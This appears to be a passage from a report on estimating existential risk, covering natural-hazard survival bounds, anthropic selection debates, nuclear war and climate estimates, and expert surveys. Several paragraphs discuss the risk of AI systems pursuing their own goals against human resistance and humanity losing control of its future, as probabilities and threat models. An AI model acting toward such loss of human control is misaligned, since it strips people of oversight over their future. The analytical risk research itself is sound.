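| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 8,700 |

If the risk varied over time, the same limits apply to its average over the whole period.

The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that humanity would have survived if the risk had been as high as the limit, not the chance that the true risk is above the limit. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone with strong enough prior reasons to expect a high risk could still believe in one after seeing the record.

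### Why Ord's estimate is lower than the bound

Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, far below 1 in 870. The two figures are compatible because 1 in 870 is an upper bound, the highest risk that fits the evidence, and many lower risks fit it too. At 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have had an 82% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries. At 1 in a million, the chance would have been 99.8%. Human survival so far is weak evidence for choosing between these two rates, so a best estimate has to draw on other evidence.

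Natural extinction risk can be estimated from how long related species survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median species on the human branch of the family tree spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for missing fossils. If the risk is constant, these medians imply an extinction risk of between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 14,000 per century, close to Ord's figure. Modern humans may have driven some of those species to extinction, in which case the purely natural risk was lower.

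Extinction rates for mammals in general lead to a similar estimate. One of the higher fossil estimates is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 5,600 chance that a given species goes extinct in a century. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses almost the same background rate, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is only 1 in 25,000 per century.

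Many of those species died out because their surroundings gradually changed or a competitor displaced them. Humans are less vulnerable to such causes because they are numerous, eat almost anything and live nearly everywhere. *Extinction of the human species* points out that human extinction would require a catastrophe that killed virtually everyone in all these environments and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Mass extinctions may therefore be a better comparison. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, which implies about a 1 in a million chance of one in any given century. A longer list of 18 implies about 1 in 300,000.

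Ord's estimate is higher than the mass-extinction figures and close to the species-lifetime ones. It also includes the risk of unrecoverable collapse, which fossil comparisons cannot measure.

### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars

Researchers can also estimate the risk from each known hazard directly, by combining how often it occurs with the chance that it would be existential. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected the frequencies below from studies published between 1988 and 2018.

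| Event | Average interval | Chance in an average century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 or 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
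| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

Asteroids are the best understood of these hazards, because astronomers can search for the objects instead of relying on long-run averages. According to *The Precipice*, astronomers had found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 km across and probably all the larger ones, and none of these will hit Earth this century. That makes this century safer than average. The remaining danger comes from comets and undiscovered asteroids. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) mentions a faint possibility that telescopes have missed many large, dark objects.

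The chance that an impact would be existential is less certain. Some researchers think a 1 km asteroid would not cause even a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years, or 1 in 150,000 per century. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, 1 in a million, is about a seventh of that. Asteroid searches and humanity's chance of surviving such an impact could easily account for the difference. According to Wiblin and colleagues, none of the deflection methods proposed so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

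Supervolcanoes are much less well understood. The two intervals in the table come from studies published in 2004 and 2018 and differ by a factor of about 65. The newer rate, 1 in 17,000 per year, is well above the 1 in 87,000 bound on extinction and slightly below the 1 in 14,000 bound, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds both. The newer rate is compatible with the 1 in 87,000 bound if most such eruptions leave survivors. At that rate, humans have lived through about 12 of them. If each had had a 50% chance of killing everybody, the chance of surviving all 12 would have been about 1 in 4,000.

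The worst eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues cite research suggesting that it reduced the human population to about 1,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this controversial. Some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape did not suffer a population crash. Flood basalts are much larger and are linked to mass extinctions, but they are much rarer.

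This means that Ord's 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes is mainly an estimate of the risk of collapse. *The Precipice* puts the world's food reserves at about six months and describes how an eruption that ruined harvests could starve billions of people and bring down civilisation, though probably only temporarily. The estimate also depends on the newer figure for how often such eruptions occur. At that frequency, about 1 in 60 eruptions would have to be existential to produce Ord's estimate, whereas at the older frequency the risk would be only 1 in 11,000 even if all of them were. Nobody has good evidence for the 1 in 60, and supervolcanoes make up almost all of Ord's total for natural risks, so the total is no more reliable than this one judgement.

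Exploding stars pose the smallest natural risk. A nearby supernova or a gamma-ray burst (an intense beam of radiation from certain stellar explosions or collisions) could damage the ozone layer and expose life to ultraviolet light. *The Precipice* gives a chance per century of about 1 in 5 million for a supernova close enough to destroy 30% of the ozone layer, and 1 in 2.5 million for a comparable burst. Ord lowers the combined risk to 1 in a billion, partly because astronomers see no likely candidates nearby. Much of this roughly 600-fold reduction is judgement, but without it stellar explosions would still add less than 1% to his total for natural risks.

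### Could survivors be misled?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to study it, so people can only study a past that humanity survived. The historical record may therefore make the world look safer than it is. Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of histories that no observer could find in their own past.

In their example, an eruption like Toba's has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50 would have an eruption in their past, which is 1 in 11. Survivors who took this as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

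The error is larger for deadlier events. If an event always killed everybody, nobody would be left to find one in the record, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such an event. They think the effect can distort estimates for impacts, supervolcanoes, stellar explosions and very strong solar flares when these rely on Earth's own history. Counting asteroids through telescopes or watching supernovae in other galaxies largely avoids the problem, but supervolcano estimates are still vulnerable because they come almost entirely from Earth's geology.

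Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this kind of selection could undermine their bound. They assumed that early humans had to take some step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the 1 in 14,000 limit rises only to about 1 in 12,000, however slow the step is on average, because people who reached it in a very dangerous world would have reached it early. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years, the few who became scientists would usually look back on about 1,000 years of history, but we look back on 200,000.

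The bound fails only if the step requires an almost fixed time of about 200,000 years and so could not have happened much sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that the record needs no correction. The example with 1,000 planets takes the true rate as given, but real survivors don't know it, and their survival is evidence about it. The example can be extended to 22 periods, with survivors who find two eruptions, to compare a true rate of 1 in 2 per period with a rate of 1 in 11. Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times more likely at the lower rate. Among survivors, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times more likely at the higher rate, which is the effect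 that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, these facts favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1.

The same holds for any number of periods. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one, the chance of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The last factor does not depend on p, so it does not affect which p fits best. The best fit is the observed frequency, k/n, as it would be when estimating the bias of a coin.

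Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a planet that was never in danger. She could clearly treat humanity's long survival as evidence that the risk was low. A human historian has the same facts. He also knows that he is the human, but that isn't evidence about the risk from volcanoes. On this view, even the small correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is a mistake, because they take for granted that humans became able to study their past, which is itself part of the evidence that the risk was low.

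The argument that survival counts as evidence seems right, but it doesn't end the dispute. It relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence conflict with this principle, and Thomas expects the point to be controversial. These theories often require a choice of reference class, the group of observers a person could have been. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that this choice makes no substantive difference as long as the group is large enough, but they apply their method to how common life is in the universe, not to extinction rates.

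This disagreement has little effect on how the threats rank. Raising Ord's estimate of total natural risk by a factor of 5.5 would give about 1 in 1,800 per century, still about 300 times lower than his estimate of total human-made risk.

### A bound from the age of the Earth

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for a bound that would hold even if the selection objection were sound. They considered only natural events that permanently sterilise a planet. For most of these, they could use the survival of objects whose destruction would not have harmed life on Earth. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

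Vacuum decay needs a different argument. Some physical theories allow that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. If one region dropped to a lower state, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so seeing intact stars and planets does not show that we are safe from it.

Tegmark and Bostrom's solution was to use the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most regions of space would be destroyed early, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed well before Earth did. In their model, the chance that observers find themselves on a planet that formed at time t is proportional to

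(rate at which habitable planets form at time t) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time before a region is destroyed. A short τ makes a planet as late as Earth very unlikely. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, which means a risk below about 1 in 10 million per century.

Kent (2005) objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the formula counts destruction from before a planet exists. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it forms, so for impacts and most other hazards, Earth's late formation is no evidence about the risk. Vacuum decay is an exception, since it would also stop later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, and they thank Kent among those who spotted loopholes in the first version.

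They also used the result to argue that particle accelerators are safe. By the estimate they used, cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so the yearly risk from accelerators should be below 1 in a trillion. Kent replied that the factor could be as low as 10 on the most cautious assumptions, and that even a risk of 1 in a trillion is not obviously acceptable when everyone alive and all future generations are at stake.

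If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need the age of the Earth. The survival of this region of space for 13.7 billion years would alone give a lower limit on τ of about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, stronger than their limit of 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

### What the survival record leaves out

The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen since early humans faced them, and some natural hazards may have become more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a government that mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and responds with missiles. Most of the deaths would come from weapons that did not exist a century ago.

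Pandemics are a more important case. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the survival argument does not quite apply to them, because modern travel has made people less safe while antibiotics, quarantine and the germ theory of disease have made them safer. He thinks these changes roughly cancel out, but he is not sure. The bound still helps to check more alarming claims. Anyone who believes that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and by as much as 870 if the limit from the whole genus *Homo* is right.

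The bound also applies only to extinction. For most of the past 200,000 years people lived by hunting and gathering, without cities, power grids or long-distance trade in food. An eruption that cooled a few summers might have killed many of them but destroyed only what their descendants could rebuild. The same eruption today could break the supply chains that feed billions of people.

Farming is only about 10,000 years old. If we apply the same calculation to that period, requiring a one-in-ten chance that farming societies would have lasted this long, the upper limit on the risk of permanent worldwide collapse is about 1 in 43 per century, which is 20 times weaker than the limit on extinction. Industrial civilisation is only two or three centuries old, so its survival so far gives almost no limit.

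## Estimating human-made risks step by step

Most human-made threats are even younger than industry. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a full-scale nuclear war. If we put 81 years into the survival formula and again require at least a one-in-ten chance of a run that long, we can rule out only risks above 94% per century. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have even shorter records. Using a rougher rule, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that surviving two centuries of industry is compatible with an existential risk of 50% per century.

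People have lived with asteroids for so long that a strike is less likely to end humanity than it first seems. We have no such record to correct our first impressions of nuclear weapons or AI, but a short record is not evidence that the risk is high. Surviving past disasters may be a little reassuring about human-made threats if humans survived because they are hard to kill, but not if they survived because disasters rarely struck.

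Anyone who wants a number for a human-made threat therefore has to build it from something other than survival.

### Ten methods and their faults

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and identifies ten methods in use or available. It rates each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness for policy and ease of use by a small research group. The table gives each method's rating for rigour and the main fault the paper identifies.

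| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general facts, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Uses no evidence about any particular threat |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends past frequencies or multiplies a few simple steps | Low | The same data can give very different answers |
| Fault trees | Works back from a disaster to the failures that could combine to cause it | Medium | Copes badly with failures that depend on one another |
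| Bayesian networks | Links many conditions through conditional probabilities | Medium to high | Starting assumptions dominate when evidence is sparse |
| Adapted scientific models | Applies existing models of climate, disease or asteroids to extreme cases | High | Most such models were not built for catastrophes, and few groups can adapt them |
| One person's judgement | Asks a single author | Low to medium | Overconfidence, often with no stated reasoning |
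| Opinion surveys | Averages many judgements | Medium | Respondents influence one another |
| Weighted surveys | Counts some people's judgements more than others' | Low to medium | Nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes |
| Structured elicitation | Trains experts, or has them explain and revise their answers | Medium to high | Slow, costly and prone to false consensus |
| Prediction markets | Reads a probability from the prices of bets | Medium | Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out |

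No method is clearly best, because the three that score highest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted scientific models and structured elicitation) are also among the hardest to carry out. 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues are most critical of researchers in their own field for repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist, and for often leaving out their reasoning or uncertainty because stating either could make them look less credible.

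Ord's figures are one person's judgement, but he sometimes reaches them by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. This works well when each step is easier to estimate than the whole, but it does not guarantee agreement. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

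The steps also need a defined end point. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied to the review that a probability means little unless it specifies how severe the catastrophe must be. "Nuclear war" could mean the use of one warhead or several thousand, and a war using at least one warhead must be at least as likely as a war using several thousand.

### A worked example: nuclear war

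Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. The product is his 1 in 1,000. He had expected a higher figure before he did the research. The 2% covers several steps, which can be written out separately:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(large war) × P(severe nuclear winter, if war) × P(collapse, if winter) × P(no recovery, if collapse)

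The evidence on the risk of a large war is mostly political, along with a history of false alarms. One US airman claims that during an alarm in 1962 two colleagues had orders to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort a missile launch. Even if the story is true, somebody still has to guess how close the launch came to happening. Martin Hellman estimated the chance of war from a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis by multiplying estimates for four steps. According to Beard and colleagues, he openly chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist".

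**Severe winter.** *The Precipice* cites climate models in which smoke from burning cities makes the growing season too short for most crops in most places for about five years. Ord considers this fairly plausible but gives it no separate probability.

**Collapse.** Billions of people could starve, but Ord doubts that civilisation would end everywhere. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia are unlikely to be major targets, the sea would moderate their climate, and their people could fish. They might keep an industrial society going even without imported microprocessors. Ord was also impressed that the scientists now working on nuclear winter do not claim it could cause extinction, though they might be expected to hold the most alarming views of it. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory, thought it could.

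**No recovery.** Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of never recovering from a collapse at 0.1%, while others put it at 90%.

The table uses Ord's 5% for war and several values for recovery, including both extremes. The 50% for a severe winter and the 10% for collapse are illustrative, because Ord gives no figure for either.

| No recovery, if collapse | Large war | Severe winter, if war | Collapse, if winter | Product |
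|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (most optimistic) | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 40% | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% (most pessimistic) | 5% | 50% | 10% | about 1 in 440 |

Most of the uncertainty is about recovery. The most optimistic and most pessimistic views of it differ by a factor of 900, whereas treating war as certain would raise the product only 20 times. This doesn't depend on the illustrative values. Even if war always led to a severe winter and the winter always led to collapse, the most optimistic view of recovery would give a risk of only 1 in 20,000. On the most pessimistic view, the combined chance of winter and collapse would need to be only about 1 in 45 to reach Ord's figure.

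The estimate also depends on how collapse is defined. Ord means the loss of civilisation everywhere, returning the world to roughly its state 15,000 years ago. He finds it very hard to see how a nuclear war could do that. He also notes that civilisation arose independently more than five times, which makes a 90% chance of no recovery hard to believe. A collapse only to pre-industrial conditions is much more likely, but the survivors would keep farming, writing and perhaps many books. They would find it harder to repeat the industrial revolution, which has happened only once. Multiplying the chance of collapse under the looser definition by the chance of recovery under the stricter one gives a figure that is not valid for either definition.

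Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the low ends of every link's range together, and then the high ends, overstates the uncertainty, because several links are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. If the estimate for each of the four links could be three times too high or too low, this method gives an error of up to 81 times in either direction. If the errors are independent and of similar size, a range for the product with the same level of confidence as the links' ranges extends only about nine times in either direction. Independence is doubtful here, since the biggest wars would tend to cause the darkest winters and leave survivors weakest.

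With moderately hopeful assumptions about recovery, the chain gives an estimate well below 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure is higher mainly because his 2% includes dangers that the chain leaves out. Nuclear weapons existed for 38 years before scientists proposed nuclear winter, so they may have other effects that nobody has thought of yet. A future arms race could also produce arsenals ten or a hundred times larger, for instance if states feared losing 99% of their weapons in a first strike. Radioactive fallout, which could not have killed everyone even at the height of the Cold War, might then threaten the species. These worries are reasonable and seem to make up much of the 2%, but they have no measured frequency.

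### How Ord reached his other figures

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change also comes mainly from what the models might have missed. He set out to show that climate change posed hardly any existential risk, but couldn't. He could nearly rule out the oceans boiling away, as they may have done on Venus, because a paper in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide would be enough to cause it. But some models allow a "moist greenhouse" with about 40°C of warming. That is also improbable, though scientists are less sure that it won't happen.

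Frozen soils and methane deposits on the sea floor each hold more carbon than humanity has emitted so far. Ord compares the methane deposits with the 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon in known fossil fuel reserves, which would warm the planet by 9–13°C if people burned them all. Scientists expect any release from the soils or the sea floor to be partial or to take many centuries. Ordinary emissions alone could still cause serious warming. If carbon dioxide doubles once or twice and each doubling adds 1.5–4.5°C, the range that the IPCC then considered likely, the total would be 1.5–9°C.

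Getting from there to an existential catastrophe is much harder. Ord looked at models with up to 20°C of warming and found that substantial parts of the world would still be habitable, especially coasts and high plateaus. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or permanent collapse. He still had a general worry about changing the climate at a rate that may have no precedent in Earth's history.

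For engineered pandemics, Ord argues from intent. A weapons designer wants to kill, whereas natural selection favours diseases that spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect. He considers laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, state weapons programmes, and small groups or individuals who want to kill everyone. He told Wiblin and colleagues that not much of the risk comes from laboratory research, partly because the altered strains are only somewhat worse than wild ones. In his 2024 talk, however, he named it among the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him in the book. States have the most resources but usually want their own people to survive. He expects small groups to account for more of the risk than states over the century, because techniques that once required a leading scientist can reach students within a year or so.

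The risk depends heavily on how many people are able to release such a pathogen. Suppose that one person in ten million would do so if able to. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them has the motive is about 1 in 10,000. If a million people have it, the chance is about 1 in 10. This calculation assumes that people with the ability are as likely as anyone else to be murderous, though years of scientific training may weed some of them out. It also leaves out whether the attack would work. The argument gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 1 in 30 to one of, say, 1 in 300.

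Ord estimates the risk from unaligned AI in two steps. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which multiply to 1 in 10. The 20% rests on an analogy with orangutans. Humans decide what happens to orangutans because humans are cleverer and cooperate better, so we could lose our position if we create something that surpasses us in those respects. Raising the 50% to 100% would only double the result, so anyone whose estimate is far above or below Ord's must disagree with the 20% or think that such systems are very unlikely to arrive.

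Ord does not break his 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen human-made threats into steps. The case for including these threats is historical. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first reactor. If a leading expert could misjudge his own subject so badly, a list of dangerous technologies for the next hundred years is bound to have gaps.

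### Changes by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of these entries. The lower estimate for climate change matters because much of his concern was about the worst cases. When he wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5°C of warming. The IPCC now considers it 95% likely that the warming would be below 5°C.

Several developments had raised the risk of nuclear war. In the book, Ord had called a war between great powers in the 2020s "almost unthinkable". Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear-armed states closer to fighting each other. New START, the last major nuclear treaty between Russia and the United States, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again, and Ord thought stockpiles would most likely start to grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the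 funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field. In the chain, the invasion makes a large war more likely, and bigger arsenals would make its consequences worse.

Some changes reduced the risk from pandemics, while others increased it. Experts had expected a Covid-19 vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Ord was also hopeful about sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in waste water, and about filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air. These work against new diseases and require little change in public behaviour. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky laboratory research continued even though credible investigators were about evenly split on whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Language models could also help people without expert training to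 make a biological weapon.

AI had changed the most. The leading systems of 2019 learned to win games and had no information about human values. Language models learn about human values from an enormous amount of writing, so the remaining difficulty is getting them to act on those values. They were also not inherently agents, which made the scenario in Ord's book, where a system pursues its own goals against human resistance, less plausible. He already expected people to build agents out of them, and developers have since done so. He considered the race between the largest technology companies a change for the worse and the new attention from governments a change for the better.

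### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks* that many well-known estimates are much too high. He began with Ord's figure for climate change because climate is one of the threats with the most evidence. If a widely quoted figure is far too high for a threat that people can check, they have less reason to trust similar reasoning about threats that can't be checked.

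Thorstad is worried about severe warming, but he thinks extinction is very unlikely even in the worst cases. He compares Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from climate change with a much longer study by Halstead. *Climate change and longtermism* puts the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. If the danger came only from warming of 6°C or more, over 1 in 10 of those cases would have to end in existential catastrophe to produce Ord's estimate. That is hard to accept when Ord expects large areas to remain habitable at 20°C of warming.

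In the discussion of Thorstad's posts, one reader defended Ord by saying that the comparison was unfair, because Halstead worked through emissions, temperatures and effects in detail, whereas Ord started from a general expectation about human extinction and adjusted it. This describes the difference well, but Ord's method makes his number harder to test. A defender could also point out that Ord's figure includes permanent collapse, so evidence against extinction alone cannot refute it, but Ord could not name a plausible route to permanent collapse either.

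A better defence concerns what the climate studies omit. *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that economic models which leave out war and mass migration cannot show how likely these are to bring down a civilisation. *Existential Change* criticises people for replacing the question of whether climate change is an existential risk with an easier one, such as whether its direct effects will make the Earth uninhabitable. Kemp (2023) thinks the usual question is not sensible, partly because climate change cannot easily be separated from other damage to the environment. If they are right, part of the problem is giving climate change its own row, as Ord's table does. But that objection does not support the number Ord puts in the row.

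Biological risk is harder to argue about. Thorstad, who planned to turn to engineered pandemics and AI after climate, said that evidence on both is scarce by nature and that he was reluctant to speculate. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had left a good deal about pandemics out of his book, since describing the most dangerous possibilities might help somebody carry them out. He accepts that readers should not simply trust people who claim to know frightening secrets. The best arguments for a high estimate may therefore never be published, and sceptics cannot know whether they exist.

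For AI, Thorstad's estimate is half a million times lower than Ord's, though it covers a shorter period. Thorstad reviewed a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that estimates the risk from power-seeking AI as a chain of conditional probabilities. Thorstad's own answers multiplied to 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. One user of the forum LessWrong wrote in a popular comment that the number made them guffaw. But six steps at 8% each would give a figure about that small, and no single step would look absurd. Whether the result is credible depends on whether the forecaster has grounds for being 92% confident that each step won't happen, even if all the earlier ones have.

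### The burden of proof

Sagan wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. On this view, anyone who says that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects should describe how that would happen. Until they do, readers may assume that the chance is negligible.

The trouble is that "negligible" is also an estimate. To put the risk below 1 in 1,000, one must be more than 99.9% confident that no existential catastrophe will follow, including by routes that nobody has modelled. The risk can be divided according to whether the models are sound:

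P(catastrophe) = P(models sound) × P(catastrophe, if sound) + P(models unsound) × P(catastrophe, if unsound)

Suppose the models are 99% likely to be sound and imply no existential risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when they are unsound, the total risk is 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. Even an excellent study can therefore leave out most of the risk.

Ord's allowance for unknown effects has roughly this form and shares its weakness. No evidence supports the 10% figure, and using 0.1% instead would lower the total a hundredfold. Anyone could also run the same calculation for another large change to the world, such as falling birth rates, and get another 1 in 1,000. A compiler who did this for every new worry could raise the total simply by making the list longer. *The most important climate change uncertainty* acknowledges the argument's limit and says that gaps in the models are no reason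 to think the risk of collapse is very high.

Low estimates can be just as poorly supported. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people, and they tended to reject the idea. When he asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and had them imagine what such a disease would be like, only one still called it impossible, because they believed public health measures would always be good enough.

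A high estimate should therefore come with a mechanism, or at least an explanation of how much of the number is an allowance for unknown ones. A very low estimate needs a reason to think that the known mechanisms are nearly all there are. For asteroids, the survival record and telescope observations provide that reason. For climate change, there is strong evidence against extinction through heat alone but only weak evidence about war and collapse in a much hotter world. For engineered pandemics and AI, both high and low estimates rest on little more than argument.

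The amount of evidence an estimate needs also depends on the decision it informs. Baum thinks risk analyses should be designed to support decisions, and many decisions don't require a precise number. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is worth its modest cost whether the risk from engineered pandemics is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000. But Ord rates climate change and nuclear war equally, at 1 in 1,000, so a funder choosing between them would need to know how much of each estimate comes from known dangers and how much from the allowance for unknown ones.

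## Asking experts and forecasters

Ord and Thorstad considered much the same arguments about AI and reached estimates half a million times apart. To avoid depending on one person's judgement, a compiler can ask many people and report the median answer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) did this informally in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* by asking participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a far more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paired specialists with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

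### Comparing the totals

The table sets the results beside the best-known estimates by individuals.

| Source | Year | What it estimates | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Human extinction | Next five centuries | 30% or more |
| Bostrom | 2002 | Existential disaster | None given | 25% or more |
| Rees | 2003 | End of present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more |
| Oxford survey | 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) |
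| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | About 17% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 1% (median) |
| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2100 | 6% (median) |

Only the Oxford survey and the tournament used nearly the same question. Both concerned extinction by 2100, and it makes little difference whether extinction means 5,000 survivors or none. So the Oxford respondents really did think extinction about three times as likely as the tournament's experts did, and 19 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

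Ord's figure should be higher than the tournament's even if everyone agreed about the facts, because he also counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, and his period is 20 years longer. Someone could accept both his 17% and the experts' 6% by assigning the other 11 percentage points to those outcomes and years. Accepting both his 17% and the superforecasters' 1% is harder, because extinction would then be a minor part of existential risk.

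Aird's database puts eight estimates of total risk on a common scale. To turn a probability p over T years into a risk per century, it assumes that the risk is the same every year:

risk per century = 1 − (1 − p)^(100/T)

For example, the Oxford survey's 19% over 92 years becomes 20.5% per century. The formula corrects only for the length of the period, and the eight results range from 1.25% to 51%, so their mean of 18.2% and median of 17.6% support Ord less strongly than they seem to. The highest figure is Rees's. One of the two lowest comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where in July 2019 the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%. The average of the eight would be different if Aird had used the Metaculus mean instead of the median, or had left Rees out for answering a different question.

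Some figures in the database were not meant to be relied on heavily. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, then called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again. In a single interview, Stuart Armstrong gave 50%, 40% and 33% as the chance of not surviving AI. For AI alone, the entries range from Fodor's 0.05%, which covers only one route to catastrophe, to 50%.

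The participants in the Oxford survey were at least all asked the same questions. They put extinction from AI and from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology equal first, at 5% each. Twelve years later, Ord included nanotechnology in a category of risks that he put at 2% in total. No nanotechnology disaster had been narrowly avoided in the meantime, so the drop probably reflects a change in what people in the field were worrying about. According to the encyclopaedia article *Global catastrophic risk*, the survey report advises taking the results "with a grain of salt", and the survey did not cover climate change.

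### How the tournament worked

Of the tournament's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. According to Bridget Williams, the organisers recruited the superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment, a forecasting company. They found the experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Some experts specialised in one threat, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others studied existential risk in general.

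The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to debate the questions. Later they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone could debate and forecast again. The teams wrote up the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

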